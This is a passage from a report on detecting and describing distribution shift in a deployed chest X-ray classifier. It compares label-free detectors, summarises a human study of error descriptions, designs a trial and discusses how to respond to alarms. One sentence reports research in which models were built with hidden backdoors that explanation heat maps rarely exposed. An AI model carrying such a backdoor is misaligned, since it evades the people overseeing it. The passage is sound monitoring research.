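| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Some, possibly late | Independent examples and a bounded loss | Average error exceeds the tolerated level |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few at each step | As above | As above |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Mistaken flags don't become more common | Large errors are probably more frequent |
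| Ginsberg and colleagues | None | The relation of label to input stays fixed | Retrained classifiers can easily contradict the original |
| Guan and Zhou | None | Confidence falls when accuracy falls | Predictions are closer to 50% |

The three methods without labels can't detect concept shift, such as a stricter definition of pneumonia, because neither the films nor the classifier's predictions change. Ginsberg and colleagues say that covariate shift is the only kind anyone can identify without labels. They also cite a large comparison in which every method of estimating a model's uncertainty became less reliable as the shift grew, which is a reason to be cautious about using confidence in particular.

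None of these tests produces a description, but two could help a team choose which films to describe. The first films on which Detectron's classifiers disagreed tended to be ones the original classifier got wrong, and an error estimator also gives each film a score. A team could describe how the high-scoring deployment films differ from the rest. That description would cover the probable harm instead of the whole shift.

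### What people conclude from examples

Someone still has to decide what to do about a described shift, and there is little evidence on whether descriptions help. Steinhardt reported in 2022 that people could use a language model's descriptions of two distributions to tell random draws from them apart. That is useful, but it concerns the data and not the errors a model makes on it. He also tested whether explanations of a model, such as heat maps of the image regions that influence its output, could show how it would behave under a shift. He built models with known defects, including hidden backdoors, and found that the explanations rarely distinguished them from normal models.

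In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) report the closest experiment with people. They showed 15 computer science students, who had some knowledge of machine learning, 12 groups of photographs each. A third of the groups came from Domino and a third from PlaneSpot, another tool that clusters images to find where a model fails. The rest were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each group, the students examined the top 20 photographs and described the kind of image on which the model did badly. The researchers then found other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that type of object.

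They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. The 20-point threshold is also strict. In the hospital's reference set, error on portable films is about 11 points above average, so "portable scan" would have counted as wrong. But the three sources ranked in the same order at the other thresholds the researchers tried.

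More worrying for monitoring, a description's fit to the examples hardly predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all those based on the two tools. The students also found PlaneSpot's groups much easier to describe than random mistakes, but their descriptions of them were not significantly more accurate. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools cause this by selecting the worst examples of each kind. For example, a tool might show twenty misread portable films of women, which suggests a problem with such films, but leave out hundreds of similar films that the classifier read correctly.

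Different people also described the same photographs differently. All three students who saw a group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two tools, and all three disagreed for 30%. A team could therefore have several people write descriptions independently and test each one.

Dunlap and colleagues advise against using VisDiff without a person to interpret its descriptions. That is sensible, but Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that a person who only looks at examples is a weak safeguard. The person also needs to measure accuracy on films that the tool didn't select. Johnson and colleagues' experiment differs from monitoring in important ways, though, because the students wrote the descriptions themselves, looked for errors instead of a shift, and weren't responsible for the model.

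Research on working teams suggests that descriptions would at least address a real need. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners said shifts were easy to detect, but in five of seven sessions they said they had trouble telling technical failures from benign changes. Some relied on business analysts who knew about marketing campaigns or supply problems that could explain a change. In four sessions, practitioners said they divided their data into customer segments and monitored each separately. The study examined current practice and did not test automatic descriptions.

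### The trial that would be needed

No published trial seems to have compared the decisions operators make when shift alarms come with and without descriptions. Such a trial should recruit people who maintain deployed models, or the clinical staff who work with them. Each participant would respond to a series of past alarms for which the researchers know the true change in error. The series should include harmful shifts, harmless shifts, and false alarms.

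The researchers would randomly assign participants to receive the alarm alone, the alarm with example images, or the alarm with examples and a description. The descriptions should come from a real system, mistakes included, because a trial that used only correct ones could not measure how much wrong ones harm decisions. A fourth group could also receive the model's measured error on the films that fit the description. Participants would choose whether to carry on, order labels, restrict the model or look for a fault. The main outcome would be the share of appropriate decisions, reported separately for alarms with right and wrong descriptions, along with the time and number of labels used.

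The trial would have to be larger than Johnson and colleagues' experiment. It would need about 170 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in appropriate decisions from 50% to 65%. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

### Acting on a description

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists investigation, pipeline repairs and retraining as the usual responses to an alert. A description of the shift can help a team choose among them, and it often suggests an easy first check.

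| Description | First check | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| "Portable scan" | Label 100 portable films | Stop using the classifier on portable films, or retrain it with more of them |
| "White line across the film" | Find out which machine took the films | Repair the detector |
| "Date printed in the corner" | Add a date to labelled reference films and run the classifier again | None, if its answers stay the same |

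The check in the last row needs no deployment labels, since the reference films already have diagnoses. It works for any change the team can imitate realistically, including the white line. It doesn't work for portable films, because nobody can turn a standing patient's film into the one the same patient would have had in bed.

Restricting the classifier is the quickest way to limit harm, but the result depends on the wording of the description. If the hospital stops using the classifier on portable films, the error on the remaining films is 8%, but radiologists must read 35% of the films without its help. If the system had returned "breathing tube" instead, the hospital might have excluded only the 20% of films that show one. That description is also true, but the hospital would still be using the classifier on portable films without a tube, and the error on the remaining films would be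 about 10%.

A wrong description can do more damage by making the shift look harmless. Suppose the system returns "elderly patient", and the team labels 100 deployment films of elderly patients. About 35 of these are portable, so the expected error is 12.2%, compared with 9.2% for elderly patients in the reference set. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the team would probably see no clear increase and dismiss the alarm, and the classifier would go on misreading one portable film in five. Without any description, the team might have opened films at random and noticed the beds in the portable ones.

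The team can guard against this by splitting both sets by the description and rerunning the shift test within each group. If "portable scan" is the whole explanation, portable deployment films should look like portable reference films, and the same should hold for standing films. If the description was "elderly patient" instead, the test should still find a shift among elderly patients, because the share of portable films has risen among them too. The test is weaker on smaller groups, and with only 100 portable films in the reference set it could miss a moderate difference. But if it does find a shift within a group, either the description is wrong or something else has also changed.
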